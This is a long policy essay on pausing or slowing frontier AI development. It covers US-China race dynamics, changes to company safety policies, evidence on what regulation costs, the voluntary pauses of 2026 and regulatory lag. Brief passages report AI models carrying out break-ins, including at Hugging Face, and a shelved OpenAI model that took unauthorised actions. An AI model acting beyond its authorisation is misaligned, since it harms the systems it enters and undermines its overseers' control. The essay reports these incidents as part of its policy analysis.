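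Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about losing the lead to rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether rivals are his real objection or whether he'd want to keep building even if China stopped.

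Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. As Parekh summarises it, they want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising only as developers prove their safeguards work. But they specify no waiting period, enforcement or role for government. A shared limit without enforcement will fail if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it might hold in an assurance game if each company can see what the others are doing.

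### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' own safety policies reflect this pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

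These clauses are good evidence for the displacement argument, because two companies that say they fear AI concluded that they couldn't promise to hold back alone. They are also what a sensible player in an assurance game would write. A promise to slow down if others do is better than no promise, but if every company makes one, they may all wait for someone else to go first. OpenAI's condition that it must stay ahead of the rival on safety limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because several companies could each stay slightly stricter than the most careless one while all their standards fell.

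Competition can also weaken a promise that a company formally keeps. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let embedded evaluators in but haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators are meant to let each company trust that the others are slowing down, so limiting their access could make any later agreement harder to reach.

There is some evidence against the displacement argument, which predicts that a careful company will lose staff. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz likes the approach but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want the job. Anthropic hasn't obviously lost customers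 or investors either. Karpf, who is no admirer, wrote in September that it was winning the AI race, had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's success shows that a company can spend more on safety than the law requires and still do well. It is weaker evidence about slowing down, because Anthropic succeeded by building frontier models as fast as almost anyone. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a better test, but the results won't be known for some time.

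Google has shown no sign of joining Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that by Google's account the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases came before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so they weren't a response to it, but they did give Anthropic's customers an alternative.

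### What China would be agreeing to

Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and China's first reactions gave little reason to doubt him. Amodei's September essay asked for China's cooperation but also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to Americans and everyone else. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

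Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied two days later that all parties should work together on AI and that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

Both governments have shown some willingness to discuss safety. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for work to start sooner on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, and Xi Jinping has proposed a global framework for governing AI. After Trump met Xi in late September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is useful after an accident, but it does not require either country to slow AI development.

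Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting Chinese access to chips, Beijing would ask, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Her question exposes a flaw in both tables, which treat the players as equals. Suppose the assurance game is right for the United States, but China values a joint slowdown at only 2 because it would leave China in second place with the chip controls still in force. If the United States slows, China gets 3 by racing and 2 by slowing. If the United States races, China gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. China does better by racing in either case. The Americans can predict this, so they do better by racing too, and the two countries could fail to agree on a slowdown even if both fear an accident.

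Easing the chip controls would make an agreement more attractive to China, but it would probably also shorten the American lead. Amodei wants to keep the controls, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips in his latest essay. Keeping them may be the right choice if China would refuse any terms, but if it would accept some, the controls could be what prevents an agreement. We can't tell which is true from the public statements so far, because officials in both countries have reasons to sound tougher than they are.

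### How long the American lead is, and what it is worth

Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Sacks said six to nine months in June, and Scher and colleagues put the gap at around six months in 2025. All three estimates put the lead at less than about a year, though the people who made them disagree about nearly everything else. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially when measured by how soon China would push the frontier forward itself. A follower can copy methods that it knows will work, so catching up may be quicker than overtaking.

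Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks such a short lead undermines the case for deregulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation significantly, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. His argument can succeed even if regulation does slow innovation significantly.

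On the first assumption, Abiri cites a finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps on benchmarks can mislead because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. But more recent estimates, which measure the gap in months, partly support him, since they suggest that Chinese developers can match most American capabilities within a year.

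An accelerationist can answer that although each advantage expires within months, American companies have replaced it with a new one every time, and that they need to keep moving to stay ahead. Abiri's argument works better against the idea that deregulation would make the lead much longer. Suppose a law makes companies test each finished model for two months before release, but lets them continue their research. Customers get every model two months late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. Repealing the law would lengthen, say, a six-month lead in released models to eight months, a one-time gain for which the country would permanently give up the required testing.

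A rule that slows research itself is different, because the delays can build up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days on the generous assumption that it applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the rule would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the delay would be shorter than a lead of 6 to 12 months, though not by much at the lower end.

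Abiri's strongest argument is about security. He worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and losing control of AI in the long term. A country that drops its safeguards exposes its own citizens, as well as everyone else, to these dangers. The Hugging Face break-in supports him, since the models responsible came from a leading American developer. In an advisory, the FBI and two other American agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. If they are right, faster American progress also speeds up China, which strengthens Abiri's case. China's commerce ministry calls the accusation groundless and says many AI companies use distillation.

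But domestic regulation removes only some of the danger, because American rules can't put safeguards on Chinese models, including the open-weight ones that Americans use. Abiri concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play", which is good advice if both countries take it but less helpful to a government whose rival is already competing.

It also isn't clear what the winner gets. Stefan Bauschard, a writer on education and AI, accepts in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. An accelerationist could reply that even a small lead might be decisive if it came when AI started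 to improve itself. That is possible, but an accident would also be most likely to harm everyone at that point, so the reply strengthens the case for agreeing not to race as well as the case for racing.

### If China refuses

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and look for ways to slow China down. This answers the most common objection to a pause, that its advocates have no plan for what to do if China refuses to slow down.

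The plan makes most sense in an assurance game, where an American pause might persuade China that slowing down is safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the time to catch up. The United States can't be sure beforehand which game it is in, so it would be giving up part of its lead to find out.

If the United States leads China by L months and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed while China carries on as before, China catches up after L / (1 − s) months.

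| American speed | Months until China catches up, from a 6-month lead | From a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 | 12 |
| Half speed | 12 | 24 |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 | 48 |

A three-month pause to open negotiations would use up between a quarter and half of the United States' lead, and negotiations of this kind can take far longer. The first strategic arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969 and led to signed agreements in May 1972, thirty months later. A complete stop of that length would last longer than any estimate of the lead. If its lead were at least seven and a half months, the United States could work at three-quarters speed for the whole thirty months without falling behind.

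But however the United States spreads out its slowdown, the total delay it can gain before China catches up equals its lead. Running at half speed for 24 months delays the frontier by 12 months, as does stopping completely for 12. Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but he estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. To gain the time he wants, he needs China to slow down as well or chip controls to lengthen the lead.

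The calculation could be wrong in either direction. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than the table's estimate. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a Chinese company that reached that stage during an American pause could quickly overtake its American rivals.

Lifland has a harder problem than Amodei. He believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and he accepts that the American lead is much shorter than that. If China refuses, his fallback gains perhaps a year, which by his own standard leaves a serious risk. He would presumably say that a year is better than nothing, and given his view of the risk, that seems right. Someone who thinks the risk is already small, as Sacks seems to, would rather keep the year's lead.

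## How much do safety requirements slow AI progress?

If the American lead over China is less than a year, it matters a great deal whether a safety requirement delays developers by two weeks or ten months. Accelerationists tend to assume a delay close to ten months, while many of their critics assume almost none. Few people have measured the effect on AI directly, so both sides take much of their evidence from other industries.

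### Breaking changes

Programmers call an update a breaking change if it stops existing software from working. Suppose thousands of programs get the date from a shared piece of code, which gives the day first, then the month. If somebody reverses the order, all those programs go wrong, even though the change took only a minute. Applied to AI, the metaphor implies that a safety requirement disrupts everything engineers built on the assumption that they wouldn't have to meet it, rather than just adding a small task at the end of development.

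Some safety requirements probably affect how AI researchers work every day. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. But publishing a safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires, needn't change how anyone trains a model.

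How much a safety requirement slows developers also depends on how much warning they get. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safeguards to match, which gave it time to prepare. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon, but it had stricter safeguards ready and released the model with them. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company argued that its policy gave it a commercial reason to finish the safeguards in time. Anthropic alone judged whether they were good enough, so the case shows only that a developer can prepare for a requirement while it continues building.

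Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, worries that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but also that research on the risks could take decades to mature. He wants companies to adopt rough commitments early and revise them often. That seems sensible for voluntary commitments, because the company that has to carry out each revision also decides when to make it. If legislators revised binding rules as often, developers might have to redo their compliance work every few months.

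### Evidence that regulation reduces innovation

The most careful evidence comes from French labour law. A French company takes on many extra duties when it reaches 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, compared companies on either side of that threshold and found that those just below it were less likely to patent. When demand for their products grew, they also innovated less in response than other companies did, presumably because growth would have taken them over the threshold. The economists fitted a model of the whole economy to these results and estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by a little over 5%.

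Aghion and colleagues' comparison of French companies on either side of a 50-employee threshold is a good design because companies with 48 and 52 employees are otherwise much alike. But the setting is very different from frontier AI. The French rules concern labour, not safety, and a developer can't stay at the frontier by staying small. The closest parallel is a company that keeps its revenue or training compute just below a legal threshold. The study also found that the rules reduced only incremental inventions. Nobody knows whether that would carry over to AI, but if it did, regulation would prevent many small improvements and few breakthroughs.

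*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found a much larger effect. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study's main weakness is that the law affected apps almost everywhere at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Many apps are also made by one or two people who will give up if legal advice costs more than the app earns. The study is therefore some evidence about startups that build products on top of frontier models, but little evidence about the companies that train those models.

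Drug approval is a closer parallel to a law that would make developers wait for permission. After 1962, American companies had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, but the law may not have caused all of that fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which at first had no such law, and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, the American rules roughly halved it.

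Some of the delay in drug approval came from a shortage of staff. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one. An AI regulator with too few engineers would cause similar delays. But drug companies also have to wait years to see how a medicine affects people, whereas a developer can test a model in days or weeks. Drug approval is therefore good evidence that a licensing agency can slow an industry a lot, but a poor guide to how much one would slow AI.

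Nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite example, is the best historical case of a breaking change. American regulators kept changing their requirements while reactors were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident cost far more than earlier ones. But costs fell in South Korea, where companies repeatedly built similar reactors.

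Regulation doesn't account for the whole American increase either. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in American nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of the containment building, which exists only for safety, had more than doubled by 2017, and they attributed only part of that increase to safety rules. So accelerationists are right that badly timed rules can do enormous damage to an industry, but they have weaker evidence that strict rules always do.

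### Evidence that safety can pay for itself

Michael Porter, a business scholar, argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods, and that the savings can exceed the cost of complying. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) tested this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, on about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries. Factories under stricter environmental policy tended to do more environmental research, and those that did more research tended to have better business performance. But the gain was smaller than the direct cost of the policy, so the factories were worse off overall.

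Aviation is a better case for the critics. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings around 1970 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Air travel grew enormously over the same period, under some of the strictest safety rules in any industry. Safety probably helped that growth, because people fly more when they think flying is safe. But we don't know how aircraft would have developed under looser rules, and the rules seem to have held back new designs for small planes. The Cessna 172, which first flew in 1955, is still in production, and in 2017 the American regulator rewrote its rules for small aircraft partly to make new designs cheaper to certify.

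Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used it at OpenAI to train a model to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method lowered scores on some standard tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax, but OpenAI recovered most of it by mixing ordinary training text back in. OpenAI developed ChatGPT from this work, so alignment research probably sped up AI more than any regulation has slowed it.

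Accelerationists can accept all of this and reply that nobody forced OpenAI to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. When safety work makes a better product, companies have a reason to do it without a law. A law adds most where safety isn't profitable, such as in keeping a model from a few dangerous customers, and those requirements are also the most likely to slow progress. The technique therefore refutes the idea that safety and usefulness always conflict, but it is little evidence of how much a binding rule would slow progress.

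### What complying with AI rules costs

There is little direct evidence on how much AI laws slow progress. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes strict technology regulation, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures objected that the think tank had applied the cost of high-risk systems far too broadly. Both estimates were made years before the rules took effect, and they concern uses such as screening job applicants, not the training of frontier models.

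Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what SB 53 costs a frontier developer. As a rough calculation, a company that employed 50 compliance specialists at $600,000 each would spend $30 million a year. That is 6% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold and 0.06% for one with revenue of $50 billion. For the largest developers, then, the paperwork is a trivial expense unless it delays their work.

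*Innovation Can't Win*, a 2024 commentary on deeplearning.ai, warns that regulation will make new models "legally risky and prohibitively expensive" to develop. It gives no figures for the expense but points to delays in Europe, where Meta withheld the image features of its Llama 3 models and Apple postponed its AI features. Europeans got Apple's features about five months after Americans did. Neither delay came from a safety requirement, since Meta's difficulty was with privacy law and Apple blamed a competition law. The delays affected European customers but didn't slow frontier development, because both companies went on developing and selling the products elsewhere.

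Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in the spring of 2023, which created something closer to an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for getting around blocks rose. The sudden ban was disruptive, which is consistent with the metaphor of the breaking change, but people adapted within days.

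Safeguards use computing power. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a set of classifiers to block jailbreaks, which increased the computing power needed for each answer by 23.7% and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. A year later, Anthropic reported a redesigned version that added about 1%. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that later versions of a safeguard can need much less computing power than the first.

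No published study seems to have isolated the effect of SB 53 or the AI Act on frontier releases or investment. The pace of progress since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 gives a crude check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a research group, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Progress might have been faster still without the law, but a law that seriously obstructed research should have left some trace, and there is no obvious one in a near-doubling of the pace. SB 53's duties are light, so this check can't show how much a heavier rule, such as a licence to train, would slow progress.

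### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily tried heavier measures. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It paused its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. The company wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Rodriguez calls the pause in the large run an expensive decision, which is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the cost. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra days after that pause ended, so the pause doesn't appear to have delayed its schedule much.

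OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Some of this slowdown would have happened even without any interest in safety, since few businesses want to buy an agent that does things they haven't allowed.

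METR found that unreleased models accounted for much of Anthropic's acceleration. Withholding a finished model from release therefore need not slow research, because the developer can still use it to build the next one.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Because the delay came before training, nobody has the model to use yet. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, some of them senior. Mathur notes that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

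Sceptics doubt that Anthropic sacrificed much. A post reproduced by Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, accuses the company of missing its schedule and rebranding the delay as "heroic moral restraint". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a better version of the complaint, which is that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

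### What six weeks cost

The best models have been gaining 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks, it would have missed 6/52 of a year's gain, or about 1.7 points. That is roughly a fifth of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which was about 8 points.

At that pace, the loss is at most 1.7 points, and probably less. Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their methods during the delay, and the January run can use whatever they learned. Scher and colleagues estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, which implies a gain of about 13% in six weeks. The model Anthropic starts in January should therefore be better than the one it would have started in November, and if the model after that arrives on time, the company will have lost nothing permanently. The security work may also replace work that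 Anthropic would have had to do later, in more of a hurry.

But Epoch's figure for the pace may be too low. If METR's multiplier of 1.9 applied to it, six weeks of progress would be about 3 points, or between 2.4 and 4.8 across METR's range. Combining the two numbers is risky, though. METR used Anthropic's own index and data that outsiders can't check, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out. Zvi Mowshowitz also notes, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the acceleration is clear only if you count models Anthropic hasn't released, whereas Epoch's trend comes largely from public ones.

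A delay might also grow, because a model that arrives late starts helping to build the next one late. METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI helping with research. Staff with access to the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. People are bad at judging their own productivity, and METR's informal polls can't correct for that. But if even a fraction of the gain is real, six weeks without the next model sets research back by more than six weeks of work at the old pace. The same applies to Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones.

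A permanent burden can set a developer back more than a pause. The table compares hypothetical requirements by how many weeks of ordinary progress each would set a developer back, assuming progress otherwise continues at a steady pace.

| Requirement | Weeks behind after one year | Weeks behind after three years |
|---|---|---|
| A single six-week halt | 6 | 6 |
| Security rules that make all research 5% slower | 2.6 | 7.8 |
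| 10% of training compute diverted to safety work | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% of training compute diverted to safety work | 14.5 | 14.5 |

The delays in the last two rows look surprisingly short because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that, for this reason, American companies would lose less ground than people expect if they gave up a large share of their chips. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute has been growing twelvefold. A developer that loses half its compute therefore falls behind by log 2 / log 12 of a year, or a little over three months. The delay would be longer if researchers also had fewer chips for the experiments that produce the efficiency gains.

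By this estimate, the restricted clusters could eventually set Anthropic back more than the publicized delay did, if they slow its researchers by at least 5%. Nobody outside the company knows whether they slow them that much.

Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so Tech Trenches is right not to credit the essay for the rise. Amodei has said that an earlier decision hurt Anthropic more. He says holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, that delay reduced Anthropic's competitive advantage, which is different from slowing AI as a whole.

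### Would an accident cost more?

Some people who want rapid AI progress favour safety requirements because they expect a serious accident to bring harsher rules than any now proposed. They think a little caution now would allow faster progress later. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* makes the case half in jest, using nuclear power as its example. It argues that Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima frightened the public in a way that statistics couldn't undo, so e/acc should want safety measures now to avoid decades of stagnation.

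Anthropic similarly warned investors in its prospectus that an incident involving any frontier AI, even another company's, could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so this isn't a forecast, but it points to a problem for the accelerationists. If one careless developer can bring down rules on everyone, each developer bears the full burden of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit. Developers would then have a selfish reason to want binding minimum standards.

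A safety requirement that delays progress by d months saves time overall if it reduces the chance of a stall lasting D months by more than d/D. For example, a requirement that causes a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) breaks even if it reduces the probability of a ten-year stall by 1.2 percentage points. For a stall of 20 months, which is how long American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people, the figure is 7 points. Whether a requirement saves time therefore depends on whether accidents cause long stalls and whether the requirement prevents those accidents.

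The record is mixed on whether accidents set a technology back. After the teenager Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, regulators halted studies and investors left. The United States didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, though the science was also harder than people had hoped. Nuclear power is weaker evidence that accidents slow progress. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the industry was in trouble before the accident, and France went on building reactors.

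The history of British car regulation is awkward for both sides. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with the British laws that once made a man with a red flag walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) reports that Britain dropped the flag in 1878, before anyone had built a petrol car, and abolished speed limits for cars altogether in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people. The next year the government imposed and enforced a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. Public anger did bring back regulation, as the backlash argument predicts, but the new rule was a sensible one that gave accelerationists little to fear. The limit was higher than the old one of 20, and it didn't stop the British from buying cars.

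Sometimes only the company at fault is punished. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and expanded. If AI accidents had similar consequences, careful developers would have little to fear from careless competitors.

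Caution may not prevent the backlash, however. When thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects around the world, the United States largely escaped because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. Congress still tightened American drug law in 1962, and Peltzman later blamed the stricter rules for the fall in new drugs. American AI safety requirements might likewise fail to protect American developers from the political reaction to an accident in China, or to one involving an open-weight model.

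Another objection, from a reader of the half-joking essay, is that the famous nuclear disasters happened in civilian reactors, while other forces drove the arms race. A backlash against AI might similarly stop hospitals from using it while defence ministries carried on, which would be a bad outcome for almost everybody in this debate.

The events of 2026 partly tested the backlash argument. KTVU lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that became public between July and September. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. Yet by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and the White House had settled for a voluntary pact. This counts against the idea that any visible failure brings sweeping rules. But nobody is known to have died in these incidents, and each historical backlash followed deaths or widespread fear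 of them, so the incidents are weak evidence of what a worse accident would do. The backlash argument is a reasonable worry, but its support is limited to a handful of cases, most of which also had other causes.

Leicht makes a version of this argument that doesn't depend on an accident. In *Failing the Future*, he argued in April 2026 that accelerationists have used their influence to prevent AI laws, so when a law finally comes, they will have no proposals of their own and others will have written it. He expected their position to collapse around 2028, when presidential candidates would need something to say about AI. By November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thought that governments would try to slow AI at some point regardless, and that without preparation they would choose a flawed method.

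Events in the autumn gave Leicht's argument some support, because the most detailed proposals for a federal law came from Anthropic, which Sacks and his allies regard as an opponent. But Leicht concedes that stalling had led to a stalemate with the critics, and that there was neither a federal ban on state laws nor substantive regulation. Accelerationists who expect AI systems to be doing most of their own research by 2028 might be content with a stalemate that lasts until then, because any rules would come after the progress they were meant to slow.

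## Does AI move too fast for lawmakers?

Technology has been speeding up while the law, if anything, has been slowing down, according to Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, he describes gridlocked legislatures, agencies that rarely revise their own regulations, and slow courts. As a result, new problems fall under outdated rules or none at all. Legal scholars often call this the "pacing problem". Marchant's short definition, in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), is that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". "Regulatory lag" is a less confusing name now that Amodei and others use "pacing" to mean slowing AI down.

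Larry Downes, who writes about technology and business, stated the same observation as a law in a 2009 book: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Adam Thierer, the free-market policy analyst who wrote that post, uses this lag to argue against regulating new technologies in advance.

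The argument is a good one. A legislature that acts early doesn't know what it is regulating. If it waits until it knows, the technology changes again during the years it takes to pass a law. Either way the law fits badly, so governments should wait for a specific harm and deal with that.

### Where the delay comes from

Lawmakers are delayed partly by a lack of knowledge. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1*, from the American Academy of Actuaries, explains that a technology's risks become clear only once many people use it, and that rules written before then may be too weak, too strict, or about something that never catches on. Amodei describes the same difficulty in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it wasn't clear what form the risks would take or how best to test for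 them.

Procedure adds more delay once the risks are known. The Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026 and at least 250 of the 435 in the House, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so even if every Democrat voted for it, its supporters would need 4 other senators. Overriding a veto from Trump takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 other senators and up to 40 other representatives. Some of what looks like lag, such as a veto, is politicians deciding not to regulate.

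Rules also become outdated. In 1986 Congress let American investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, so it seemed reasonable to assume that anyone who left a message on a server for six months had abandoned it. By 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled that the police needed a warrant, people routinely kept old emails. Compute thresholds become outdated in a similar way, because the same capability takes less compute each year.

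Amodei expects that with a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, 95% of the compliance work could go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. He says Anthropic has had this trouble with its own voluntary policy, which it can at least rewrite.

Fixing one of these delays can make another worse. A legislature that cuts its procedure to a few weeks will know less when it votes, while waiting for good evidence delays action.

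### Five years of the AI Act

METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The table applies that average to each stage of the EU's AI Act.

| Stage | Ended | Days | Doublings at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
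| From the Commission's proposal (21 April 2021) to a political deal | 9 December 2023 | 962 | 4.9 |
| From the deal to entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 236 | 1.2 |
| From entry into force to the first duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 366 | 1.9 |
| From those duties to the power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 365 | 1.9 |
| Total | | 1,929 | 9.8 |

Ten doublings would make the tasks about a thousand times longer. This figure is extrapolated from an average, not measured at each date. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. That correction is only about a third of a doubling, so it hardly changes the total, and progress since 2024 has been much faster than the average. A better reason for caution is that a model's danger doesn't grow in proportion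 to the length of the tasks it can handle, and a duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense in 2026 as it did in 2021.

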